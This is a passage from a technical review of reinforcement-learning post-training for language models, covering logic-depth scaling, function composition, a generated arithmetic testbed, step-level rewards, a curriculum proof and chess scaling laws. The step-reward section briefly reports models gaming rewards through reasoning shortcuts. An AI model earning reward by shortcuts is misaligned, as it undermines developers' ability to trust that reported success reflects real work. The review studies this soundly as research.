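The exponent $\gamma$ rose from 1.05 with only "if–then" rules to 2.60 with all five kinds. Doubling the depth therefore about doubled the training needed with "if–then" rules alone, but multiplied it by about six with all five kinds. With "if–then" and "and" rules, raising the depth gradually during training gave an exponent of 1.33, compared with 2.36 for training only on the deepest problems.

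Richer logic took more training but transferred better. After RL in the richest setting, the model's average score across eight mathematics and science benchmarks rose 10.66 points, from 49.39% to 60.05%. In the two simplest settings, it levelled off at about 52%. Longer training does not fully explain the difference, because after about 100 steps each, the gain was 2.32 points in the simplest setting and 6.33 in the richest. Neither SFT nor RL with rewards unrelated to correctness reproduced the benefit. The RL control matters because this is a Qwen model, and spurious rewards have raised the scores of some Qwen models in other experiments.

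The models trained on the deepest problems could solve proofs deeper than those in training, but even they fell to chance at about three times the training depth. Wang and colleagues take the smooth power law as evidence that the architecture itself does not rule out long chains of reasoning. Their results support this for the depths they tried, but each increase in depth required more training.

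### What pretraining had already taught

Only part of the task was new to Llama. It had not seen func_16 before, but its training data included a great deal of Python, in which programmers constantly pass the result of one function to another. The functions themselves are ordinary operations such as reversing a string or shifting its letters. Yuan and colleagues first taught the model new names for familiar operations, then rewarded it for using them in a familiar notation.

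The first stage may even have suppressed an ability to compose functions that the model already had. Its 116,000 examples each contained a single function, and afterwards the model's most common error on nested problems was to treat them as if they contained only one. Fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B on letter puzzles showed how narrow a model can become after training on one kind of task. If something similar happened here, RL on pairs partly restored the suppressed ability. All the string comparisons start from the model after the first stage, so they cannot show whether RL restored the ability or taught it. Giving the original Llama the nested problems together with the functions' code would be a simple test. If it solved them, it could already compose functions and lacked only the link between the new names and that skill.

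Yuan and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They distinguish particular composed skills from the general ability to learn compositions, and by "new skills" they mean the composed ones. Under that definition, the rise in pass@k is good evidence for their claim, but it is much weaker evidence that RL created the ability to compose, which a reader might infer from the transfer to Countdown.

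This objection may also apply to Manufactoria, although its programming language was new. Detecting a sequence by tracking how much of it has appeared is a textbook method, and the model already proposes it in a pre-RL attempt printed by Sun and colleagues. The program in that attempt left out required instruction names and rejected any tape that did not begin with the sequence. In the printed post-RL solution, the model used valid instructions and returned to the right earlier point when a match broke off. Both changes are improvements, and the second is central to the method. But one pair of examples cannot show how many of the original failures came from the unfamiliar notation and how many from faulty reasoning.

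The same doubt applies to transfer. Qwen3's developers had already trained it extensively on reasoning, and Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode that produces long traces. Wang and colleagues left this mode off, but their models began to write long traces during RL. Some of the gain on mathematics benchmarks may therefore come from RL restoring a behavior the model had learned earlier, which the richer logic problems may have encouraged more strongly.

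Comparisons that start from the same model are still valid despite this. Yuan and colleagues can attribute the difference between 27% and nearly zero on chains of three to the choice of RL problems, because the two runs were identical before RL. But they can't tell whether RL could have produced the same gain without pretraining on nested code. Testing that requires controlling pretraining too, as *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* does with its symbol-rewriting task.

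## Arithmetic graphs with every training stage controlled

The string and programming studies controlled only the data used in RL. Zhang and colleagues also controlled the pretraining and mid-training data, using arithmetic word problems from a generator. They concluded that RL expands what a model can do only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the RL problems are at the model's *edge of competence*, meaning hard but not out of reach.

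### How the testbed works

The generator builds on GSM-∞, which Kabra and colleagues also used for RL. Each problem starts as a dependency graph like those in iGSM, with quantities linked by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Its difficulty is the number of operations. A template then turns the graph into a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. The researchers can add operations to a problem without changing its setting, or move the same graph from a zoo to a school.

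In one school problem, Westhaven has 3 high schools, the same number of elementary schools, and 2 medical schools. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools in total, and Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford. Evervale has as many elementary schools as its high schools and Westhaven's medical schools combined. Evervale has 22 schools in all, and the task is to find how many are high schools.

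| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary schools, Westhaven | same as high schools | 3 |
| All schools, Westhaven | 3 + 3 + 2 | 8 |
| Medical schools, Brightford | same as all schools in Westhaven | 8 |
| Medical schools, Evervale | 2 × 8 | 16 |
| Elementary schools, Evervale | x + 2 | – |
| All schools, Evervale | x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22 | x = 2 |

The problem doesn't include the rule that a city's total is the sum of its three kinds of school, so the model must have learned it from other problems.

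A program parses each solution and checks, for every quantity in the reference graph, that the model computed the right value from the right earlier quantities. A solution counts as correct only if all these steps and the final answer are right, but extra steps are allowed. Zhang and colleagues apply this rule to all their pass@k scores, so lucky guesses cannot inflate them. The rule can also reject sound work, such as a solution that gives the number of elementary schools in Westhaven as 3 without referring to the high schools.

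The models have 100 million parameters and use the Qwen2.5 architecture but start from random weights. In the main experiment, they trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with worked solutions, divided evenly among the three settings. The problems had 2 to 10 operations, and half of the data had 8 to 10.

### RL at four levels of difficulty

After pretraining, the model could solve nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations within 128 tries, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then did four separate GRPO runs from this model, on about 200,000 problems each, and varied only the number of operations in the problems.

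| Operations in the RL problems | Reward during RL |
|---|---|
| 7–10 (8–10 in the appendix) | levels off |
| 9–12 | rises |
| 11–14 | rises |
| 17–20 | levels off |

On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer test problems, RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 as well, by up to 42 points. For test problems with 15 to 20 operations, it also raised the probability the model gave to correct solutions more than RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations did.

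No training method could have raised pass@128 much on the easy problems, because it was already close to 100%. That half of the result reflects the choice of test more than a limit of RL. This ceiling also weakens Zhang and colleagues' explanation of Yue and colleagues' findings, which is that pretraining had already covered the benchmarks. Yue and colleagues' base model still failed on about 31% of held-out Omni-MATH problems after 256 tries, and RL did not reduce that share. If the edge of competence explains this case, the remaining problems must have been too hard rather than already covered by pretraining.

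### Why RL needs both successes and failures

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to a problem, and $r(y)$ the reward for that answer. Training follows the gradient of the expected reward,

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

If every answer the model might give earns the same reward $c$, the left-hand side is $c\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Moving probability from one failure to another, or from one success to another, cannot change the expected reward.

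GRPO uses only a sample of answers, but it also gets no gradient from the reward when all the answers in a group have equal rewards. Standard implementations set the group's advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the group affects the update only through the KL penalty, if there is one.

A problem is therefore useful only when its group contains both right and wrong answers. If each of $G$ answers is right with probability $p$, the chance of this is

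$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

Zhang and colleagues' compute formula assumes six answers per problem, and their batches contain 1,024 problems.

| Success rate per try | pass@128 | Groups of six with mixed results | Useful problems per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 6% | 60 |
| 50% | 100% | 97% | 992 |
| 10% | 100% | 47% | 480 |
| 1% | 72% | 6% | 60 |
| 0.1% | 12% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.06% | fewer than 1 |

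The edge has no sharp boundary, since even at a success rate of 0.1%, each batch still contains a few problems useful for RL. *DAPO* (2025) avoids wasted updates by sampling extra problems and discarding those where every attempt gets the same result, but this does not help the model solve the problems that are too hard.

Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one try but solves when given many. They also suggest repeating the selection during training, because the model becomes able to solve problems that were once too hard.

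*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found similar evidence in language models trained on mathematics. RL on easy problems lowered pass@k, while RL on hard ones steadily raised pass@128 on problems the base model had never solved. Long training on hard problems still lowered pass@128 overall, because the model lost the ability to solve some easier ones. An average over a benchmark can therefore hide gains on its hardest problems.

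### More reliable steps can look like a new ability

Zhang and colleagues treat the gains on longer problems as evidence that RL composes known operations in new ways. A simpler explanation is that RL made each step more reliable. For example, if a model has a fixed, independent probability of performing each operation correctly, RL might raise that probability from 70% to 90%.

| Problem length | pass@1, before → after | pass@128, before → after |
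|---|---|---|
| 5 operations | 17% → 59% | 100% → 100% |
| 20 operations | 0.08% → 12% | 10% → 100% |

A single improvement in an existing skill produces sharpening on short problems and expansion on long ones, the pattern Zhang and colleagues found. The base model's actual scores fell more steeply with length than this calculation predicts, probably because its steps also became less reliable once problems were longer than any in pretraining. RL may have repaired that.

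The expansion is real, but a "new" ability here means performing more operations of known kinds, so Davis's objection to iGSM applies again. Measuring accuracy per step before and after RL would help show whether anything changed besides reliability.

Another set of runs tested the edge-of-competence account by varying the pretraining data while keeping the RL problems at 11 to 14 operations. The share of pretraining problems with 8 to 10 operations, near the top of the pretraining range, varied from almost none to half. The final model was always better when this share was larger, but RL itself added the most when the share was 20%, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. At higher shares, RL added only a modest amount. How much the same RL problems helped thus depended on what the model had already learned, as the account predicts.

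### How much pretraining a new setting needs

To test transfer between settings, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, plus a small share of school problems or none. In the main experiment, the school problems in pretraining had only two operations, and RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of every length. Two experiments in the appendix varied the share of school problems in RL.

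| School problems in pretraining | School problems in RL | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | RL fails |
| 0.1%, two operations | 50% | RL fails |
| 1%, two operations | 50% | success up to 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations | 0–1% | little transfer |
| 1%, two operations | 10% | pass@128 rises by over 76 points |
| 0.1%, 2–20 operations | none | substantial transfer |

The same RL data had almost no effect after one pretraining run but raised pass@128 by up to 60 points after another, so the stages interact here as they did in the fraction example.

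Zhang and colleagues conclude that about 1% exposure in pretraining is enough for transfer to a new setting, and they advise developers to prefer broad coverage of basic skills to complex examples. Their last experiment undercuts both points, because 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer when pretraining included school problems of every length, even without any school problems in RL. The threshold therefore depends on the content of the examples as well as their number.

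It may also depend on their absolute number. In this testbed, 1% is 100 million tokens, which would be about 0.0007% of the 14.8-trillion-token corpus behind DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues always pretrained on 10 billion tokens, so their results cannot show whether the percentage or the number matters.

One likely reason for failure at zero exposure is that such a model has never had to write the vocabulary of school problems. It may be unable to produce a complete solution that earns a reward, even if it can do the arithmetic. Web text contains the words for almost any ordinary setting, so a model trained on it would rarely have zero exposure to the vocabulary it needs.

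Zhang and colleagues also compared the graphs of correct solutions to school problems with the graphs of zoo problems. The graphs were similar for short problems and less similar for long ones, and they interpret this difference as the model creating new reasoning structures. But under their scoring rule, a correct solution has to reproduce the graph of the problem it answers, so the comparison mostly reflects which problems the model could solve.

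### Dividing a budget between mid-training and RL

In the next experiment, the model could receive mid-training on longer problems before RL. To compare the two stages fairly, Zhang and colleagues converted the compute used for RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens.

For a model with $P$ parameters, next-token training takes about $6P$ calculations per token, of which $2P$ are for the prediction and $4P$ for working out the update. RL takes about $10P$. Generating a token takes $2P$, evaluating it under the starting model for the KL penalty takes another $2P$, and the update takes $6P$. RL on $N$ problems, with $r$ answers of length $L$ to each, therefore costs as much as mid-training on

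$$T_{\text{RL}}=\frac{10P}{6P}\,NrL=\frac{5}{3}NrL$$

tokens. With six answers and a length of 2,048 tokens, one RL problem costs as much as 20,480 tokens of mid-training. The formula charges every answer as if it filled the whole available length, so it probably overstates the cost of RL on shorter problems.

Mid-training and RL both used mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations, and RL received 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the budget. Giving RL 20% produced the best pass@1 on test problems of that length, while 80% was best on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues report that mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on these harder problems.

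That advantage depends on the budget and the measure. The main comparison pairs 1 billion tokens of mid-training with 100 steps of RL, equivalent to about 2.1 billion tokens by the formula. In the appendix, which matches the budgets properly, spending 80% on RL gave the best pass@128 on the hardest problems at 4.2 billion tokens, but RL alone was best from 8.4 billion upwards. Zhang and colleagues use pass@128 to identify true gains in capability, so by their own standard, skipping mid-training is better at larger budgets. Shen and colleagues likewise found in chess that the best share of compute for pretraining, the earlier stage in their setup, falls as scale grows.

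Even with equal compute, mid-training and RL also use different information. Mid-training shows the model complete worked solutions, while RL from answers alone requires only a way to check those answers. Producing solutions with the generator takes almost no effort, but for most real problems a person or another model has to write them.

One way around this is to have the model write its own mid-training data. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that mid-training on such data raised average pass@64 after RL from 44.21% to 48.09% on real mathematics benchmarks. Qu suggests judging mid-training data by the results after RL, since the data that give the best scores before RL may not prepare the model best for it.

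### Rewarding steps as well as answers

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, RL that rewards only final answers settles on faulty reasoning steps if the base model chooses the correct ones too rarely.

Zhang and colleagues' parser made it possible to reward the steps directly. They combined the usual reward for the answer, $R_{\text{out}}$, with the share of steps that were right, $R_{\text{pv}}$:

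$$R=\alpha R_{\text{out}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{pv}}.$$

They also tried a strict version that rewards a right answer only if every step is right. For a 12-step problem, the rewards would differ as follows:

| Solution | Answer only | Mixed, α = 0.2 | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 12 steps right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, 9 steps right | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, 11 steps right | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |

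The mixed reward can distinguish between solutions even when every answer in a group is wrong. In principle, this could help RL learn from problems beyond the usual edge of competence, much as partial credit did for the factory puzzles. The strict reward makes successes rarer, which narrows the range of useful problems.

Zhang and colleagues trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations and report that step rewards improved pass@1 by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 and reduced structural errors in the solutions. But an audit of their released data, the ICML 2026 Agent Reproducibility Challenge's *Reproduction logbook*, contradicts part of this result. It reports that on the hardest problems, the rate of shortcuts fell from 46% to 38% and 25% with step rewards, while pass@128 fell from 42.8% to 3.1% and 0.7%.

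The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Pass@1 cannot exceed pass@128 on the same problems, so a model with a pass@128 of 0.7% cannot have gained four percentage points at pass@1. Either the numbers come from different runs or scoring rules, or some of them are wrong.

The audit also has limits. It was part of a challenge in which participants used coding agents to re-test conference papers and an automated judge checked the results, as ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) describes. The audit trained no models, and it upheld the paper's five other claims only by checking published figures, data and models for consistency, which is a much weaker test than repeating the experiments. For now, the evidence that step rewards reduce shortcuts is better than the evidence that they help the model solve more problems. In the abstract of their ICML version, Zhang and colleagues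 still credit step rewards with less reward hacking (earning reward through shortcuts) and more faithful reasoning.

### One model size and a familiar format

All these results come from models with 100 million parameters. *Echo Chamber* showed that model size can affect the outcome of RL, which favoured different answer formats in its smaller and larger models. *PRISM* (2026) extends the study of mid-training and RL to models with 3 to 24 billion parameters from four families, but it starts from existing models and so does not control pretraining.

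The setup makes the experiments cleaner, but they cannot show how RL leads a model that seldom reasons step by step to start doing so, and using a larger model would not change this. Pretraining consisted of worked solutions in the exact format the parser accepts, so the model could already write reasoning traces before RL began. Zhang and colleagues give this as their reason for skipping SFT.

### A proof that RL needs some easier problems

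*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at Tel Aviv University, uses a simpler task to study mathematically which training problems RL needs. The input is a starting point and a scrambled list of arrows that form two separate chains of $n$ points. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of a chain, and it earns a reward if that chain contains the starting point.

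Following the arrows is the efficient solution, but a model that wandered back and forth along the right chain would eventually earn the same reward. The proofs concern a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. Before RL, it is slightly more likely to step forwards than backwards, and it can also jump to the other chain.

The positive theorem assumes that a share $c$ of training problems start within a fixed distance of the end. RL then makes every step a forward step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, in a time that grows no faster than

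$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The trained model can follow a chain from any starting point, even one further from the end than any in training. The theorem also requires the other training problems to start far from the end. The researchers think this condition comes from their method of proof, and in their experiments the model learned without it.

The negative theorem covers training data in which every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. On such data, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

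The difference comes from the jumps. Once the model has jumped to an unconnected point, symmetry makes it equally likely to finish at either end. If $h$ is the chance of at least one such jump and $\bar S$ is the success rate without one, the overall success rate is

$$(1-h)\bar S+\tfrac12 h.$$

Suppose each step has a 20% chance of a jump. A model that starts three steps from the end and goes straight there avoids jumping about half the time, so better steps clearly improve its reward. From 50 steps away, it avoids jumping only about once in 70,000 attempts, so its reward is almost a coin toss whatever steps it chooses.

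This qualifies the idea of the edge of competence. On the long chains, about half the answers succeed, so nearly every GRPO group would contain both successes and failures. The model still learns almost nothing from RL, because success is barely related to the quality of the steps. Checking the steps would reveal this problem, but choosing problems by pass@k would not, because 128 attempts with roughly even odds almost always include a success.

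The researchers then tested the prediction in Zhang and colleagues' testbed, with the same pretraining recipe and RL settings. They varied the RL problems and measured pass@128 on 197 problems with 20 operations, checking only the final answer.

| Operations in the RL problems | pass@128 at 20 operations |
|---|---|
| 20 only | 43.15% |
| 17, 18, 19 and 20 | 48.22% |
| 10, 13, 17 and 20 | 80.20% |
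| every number from 10 to 17 | 78.68% |
| every number from 10 to 20 | 84.77% |

RL on problems with 10 to 17 operations prepared the model for 20-operation problems far better than RL on 20-operation problems alone. Variety does not explain the difference, because the two training sets with four problem lengths had very different results. Hard problems also did no harm when the data included easier ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which the model progresses from easier problems to slightly harder ones and stalls for a long time where the gap in difficulty is too large. Gaps of three or four operations were evidently small enough in this experiment.

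The 43% score is harder to interpret. The researchers describe training without simple examples as a complete failure, but the table does not include the base model, and with 128 tries a model can reach right answers through wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues' base model scored near zero, but they required every step to be right, so the two scores are not comparable.

The failure was clearer in two language models with about 3 billion parameters and no special pretraining for the task. Their task was to solve systems of 15 equations in which every answer is 0 or 1. After RL on only the deepest problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 52.9% on problems of that depth and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 50.2%, both close to chance. After RL on a mixture of depths, they scored 96.2% and 99.3%. They still scored 91.6% and 98.6% when the mixture left out the deepest problems. The benefit of easier problems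 therefore does not depend on Zhang and colleagues' small model or on pretraining in the format of the task.

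## Chess: predicting the gains from RL

Zhang and colleagues kept model size and the amount of pretraining fixed, so their results cannot show how the gains from RL change as pretraining grows. Shen and colleagues measured this in July 2026 with language models that play chess. They varied model size, the number of pretraining tokens and the amount of RL, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score after RL from its pretraining.

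### Why chess

Unlike generated arithmetic, chess has a huge body of data that people produced for their own reasons. Lichess, a free chess website, publishes records of its games and has a collection of 5.68 million puzzles. The games include blunders and players of very different strength, so a model trained to predict them learns from data of uneven quality, as a model trained on web pages does.

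The chess models have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, compared with about 100,000 for an ordinary language model. Each move names the piece, the square it leaves and the square it reaches, so Ng1f3 moves a knight from g1 to f3. Every puzzle has one correct line of play, so a program can check answers exactly.

Other researchers have applied RL to chess, starting from general language models. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), all the models levelled off far below expert strength, apparently because they had learned too little about chess in pretraining. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chess and found that several measurements taken after SFT predicted its performance after RL. Both results suggest that the gains from RL depend heavily on the starting model,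 but testing this directly requires varying the pretraining.

### From human games to puzzles

Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on fast games that people played on Lichess in 2022. They sampled the games to represent players of all strengths, from ratings of 800 (weak) to 3000 (among the best on the site). The full corpus has 54 billion tokens.

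Lichess takes its puzzles from real games, so a model could have been trained on the game in which someone played the solution. To prevent this, the researchers replayed every game in the corpus and discarded any that reached a position from the post-training or test puzzles, with the same pieces on the same squares and the same side to move. This catches more overlap than searching for matching text, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. It rules out the kind of recall that makes the Qwen results on MATH-500 hard to interpret, although the models could still learn common tactical patterns from other games, as intended.

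For SFT, the researchers needed reasoning traces, and chess games don't include any. They built them for 33,000 puzzles in four steps:

1. A pretrained model with 200 million parameters proposes eight first moves. From each, it plays out several continuations, on average eight continuations of about five moves.
2. A program removes illegal moves and merges continuations that begin the same way, which produces a tree of possible games.
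3. The program writes out the tree branch by branch, with a separator between lines of play. This text is the trace.
4. A chess engine such as Stockfish picks the best of the sampled continuations, and this becomes the answer.

The resulting trace lists lines that a player might consider, with no explanation in words. Since the same 200-million-parameter model generated the traces for every size, the smallest models learned partly from a stronger player and the largest from a weaker one. This complicates comparisons between sizes, but it doesn't undermine comparisons between models of the same size with different amounts of pretraining. An error in the setup also complicates comparisons between sizes. SFT used longer texts than pretraining, and the researchers meant to adjust how the models encode positions in a text to allow for this, but the adjustment was not applied. Correcting the error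 improved scores after SFT, especially for small models.

The last stage was GRPO on 62,300 puzzles, most of them easy. The model wrote a trace and played its first move, the program played the opponent's reply, and this repeated until the puzzle ended. The reward was 1 if all the model's moves were right and 0 otherwise. In one puzzle from the paper, Black gives check with a rook, sacrifices the queen, recaptures with check and mates on the fourth move. A model that finds the first three moves but misses the mate gets a reward of 0.

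### What pretraining alone achieves

The researchers measured compute in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and counted them per token much as Zhang and colleagues did. For pretraining, they fitted the loss $L$ on unseen games to a formula from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced:

$$L(N,T)=E+\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{T^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of pretraining tokens. The constant $E$, here 0.412, is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will play. In chess, $\alpha$ is about 0.40 and $\beta$ about 0.68. Hoffmann and colleagues' values for ordinary text were about 0.34 and 0.28. Doubling the data therefore removes about 38% of the last term in chess but only 18% in ordinary text.

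The formula implies a best model size for each compute budget. pavelslab-nyu's *Chess-SFT-Models*, the page for the released models, gives their scores on one of the study's puzzle benchmarks after SFT. Four of these models were pretrained with almost exactly the same compute, $6.5\times10^{18}$ FLOPs.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | pass@1 after SFT | pass@16 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 53 billion | 10.6% | 49.8% |
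| 50 million | 23 billion | 20.1% | 64.9% |
| 200 million | 5.3 billion | 30.3% | 73.9% |
| 680 million | 1.6 billion | 28.8% | 68.0% |

The smallest model was trained on 33 times as many tokens as the largest but didn't have enough parameters to benefit much from them, and the largest was trained on too few tokens for its size.

### From an S-shaped curve to a straight line

For the RL stage, Shen and colleagues started from a law by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Khatri's team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single training chip) to study RL on mathematics, mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters. The success rate $R$ on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, in the logarithm of the RL compute $C$:

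$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{\gamma}}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the success rate before RL, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $\gamma$ sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02. But each curve describes a single starting model, and Khatri and colleagues suggest a law that also covers pretraining compute as a natural next step.

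Most of the chess runs ended well before their ceiling, so the data could not pin down $A$. Shen and colleagues therefore approximated the part of the curve they could see by its tangent. Let $u$ be the share of the possible gain that the model has already made:

$$u=\frac{R-R_0}{A-R_0}=\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{\gamma}}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\log_{10}C$ gives the slope of the curve,

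$$B=\frac{dR}{d\log_{10}C}=\gamma\ln(10)\,(A-R_0)\,u(1-u).$$

Near some reference amount of compute $C_{\text{ref}}$, where the success rate is $R_{\text{ref}}$, the first-order Taylor expansion is then

$$R(C)\approx R_{\text{ref}}+B\,(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}).$$

On this line, every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount $B$ to the success rate. By the formula for $B$, when a run has made 10% or 90% of its possible gain, its slope is only about a third of what it is halfway up, since $0.1\times0.9=0.09$ and $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. Two models can therefore have different slopes just because they are at different points on similar curves.

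### Fitting the level and the slope

Shen and colleagues fitted such a line to each of 36 RL runs, which started from models with 20, 50, 200 or 680 million parameters. They measured pass@1 on puzzles rated between 1600 and 2400 because the stronger models already scored close to the maximum on easier ones. Each fit gave a level $R_{\text{ref}}$ and a slope $B$, and the researchers asked whether pretraining predicts both.

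It predicts the level very well. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and level, which compares only the order of the runs, was between 0.93 and 0.99 in size, depending on the choice of $C_{\text{ref}}$. A lower loss went with a higher level. The slope had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, and taking model size into account as well improved the fit. Together these relationships give the joint law

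$$R=f\big(L(N,T)\big)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $g$ is a constant plus a multiple of $\log_{10}T$ and a multiple of $\log_{10}N$. For the level, the researchers chose an exponential curve. With $C_{\text{ref}}$ at $10^{20}$ FLOPs, the fitted version is

$$f(L)=0.0314+129.85\,e^{-12.85L}.$$

For example, a model with a loss of 0.50 gives the actual next token a geometric mean probability of about 61%. The exponential term is $129.85\times e^{-6.425}$, or about 0.210, so the predicted pass@1 is 0.242. The rest of this table comes from the appendix's fitted curves for other values of $C_{\text{ref}}$ and its rougher curve for the score before RL.

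| Pretraining loss | After SFT | After $10^{18}$ FLOPs of RL | After $10^{19}$ | After $10^{20}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 17% | 20% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 17% | 32% | 38% | 43% |

In this example, better pretraining both raises the score at the start of RL and enlarges the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. That gain is about 5.4 points at a loss of 0.45, 3.8 at 0.50 and 2.6 at 0.55. To go from 17% to 32% by RL alone, the model with a loss of 0.50 would need more than four further tenfold increases in RL compute, and its trend would have to hold throughout. By the pretraining formula, lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 takes only about 30 times as much pretraining compute.

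Pretraining loss already predicts the models' performance well after SFT, with a correlation of 0.92, so much of its ability to predict the level after RL reflects how good the models were before RL. The slope is more direct evidence about RL, but it is noisier than the level.

The highest correlation, 0.99, also depends on extrapolation. Each RL step used 2,048 answers of at most 3,072 tokens. According to *Chess-RL-Models*, Pre2Post-Chess-RL's public collection of checkpoints, the runs with 20 million parameters lasted at most 5,000 steps. Even with every answer at the maximum length, such a run would have used less than a tenth of $10^{20}$ FLOPs. For the small models, the "level at $10^{20}$" is therefore extrapolated from the fitted line, far beyond the end of the run. This does little to weaken the evidence for the law within the measured range, since $f$ fits almost as closely at $10^{18}$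 FLOPs. But the rise from 0.93 to 0.99 is weak evidence that models follow the law more closely as they get more RL.

### How well the law predicts new runs

To test the law, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time, refitted $f$ and $g$ to the other 35, and predicted the omitted run's whole RL curve. The root-mean-square error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the run's measured pretraining loss, and 1.9 points when they also predicted that loss from model size and number of tokens.

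These errors are small compared with the differences between models, but not compared with the rise within a single run. In the stricter test, the median $R^2$ was −0.86, so for at least half of the runs, a flat line at the run's own average would have fit the data better than the law's prediction. Shen and colleagues attribute negative values to runs whose curves hardly rise, where even a small error can lower $R^2$ sharply. That explanation is fair, but it also means that the law is much better at ranking models than at tracing how one model improves. With the measured loss, the median $R^2$ was 0.65, so it would be better to pretrain the model and measure its loss before forecasting the gains from RL.

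A harder test is to leave out every run of one size, including its pretraining data.

| Size left out | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 1.3 points |
| 50 million | 1.6 points |
| 200 million | 1.7 points |
| 680 million | 4.8 points |

Developers usually want to predict results for a model larger than any they have trained, and only the last row tests that. Shen and colleagues therefore expect an error of at least 4.8 points beyond 680 million parameters. They also tested two new sizes within the range, 32 and 410 million parameters, and the typical error was 2.3 points. Both 410-million-parameter runs did better than predicted.

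The refits also show that the effect of pretraining data on $g$ is better determined than the effect of model size. Tenfold more pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the slope, whichever model size was left out, while tenfold more parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. With only four sizes, the claim that data matter for the speed of improvement is more secure than the claim that they matter about twice as much as size. Other researchers cannot yet recheck the whole fit because the public checkpoints lack ten of the runs at the two larger sizes.

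### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

In the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. This is partly to be expected when model size is fixed, since a small model soon gains little from more pretraining games. Going from 21 to 53 billion pretraining tokens raised the model's pass@1 after SFT only from 9.8% to 10.6%.

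Shen and colleagues also let model size vary, using the joint law to predict the performance of combinations they had not trained. They considered 13 sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters and total budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOPs, with about 400 ways of splitting each budget. The best combinations, one for each budget, form the *compute-optimal frontier*. Along it, RL's share of compute rises from about 20% when the 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice to about 28% when the 680-million-parameter model does. The best number of pretraining tokens stays close to the optimum given by the pretraining formula alone for the same pretraining compute.

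A short calculation explains why the share rises. Suppose that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute $C_{\text{pt}}$ adds $P$ points and a tenfold increase in RL compute adds $B$ points. The next FLOP then adds an amount proportional to $P/C_{\text{pt}}$ if it goes to pretraining and to $B/C_{\text{RL}}$ if it goes to RL. At the best split these are equal, so

$$\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{pt}}}=\frac{B}{P}.$$

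This ignores SFT and the effect of pretraining on the slope. At a loss of 0.50, the fitted curves give a $P$ of about 10.9 points and a $B$ of about 3.8, so RL gets 26% of the compute. At a loss of 0.45, they give about 9.8 and 5.4, and RL's share rises to about 36%. As the loss approaches its floor, pretraining contributes less and RL contributes more.

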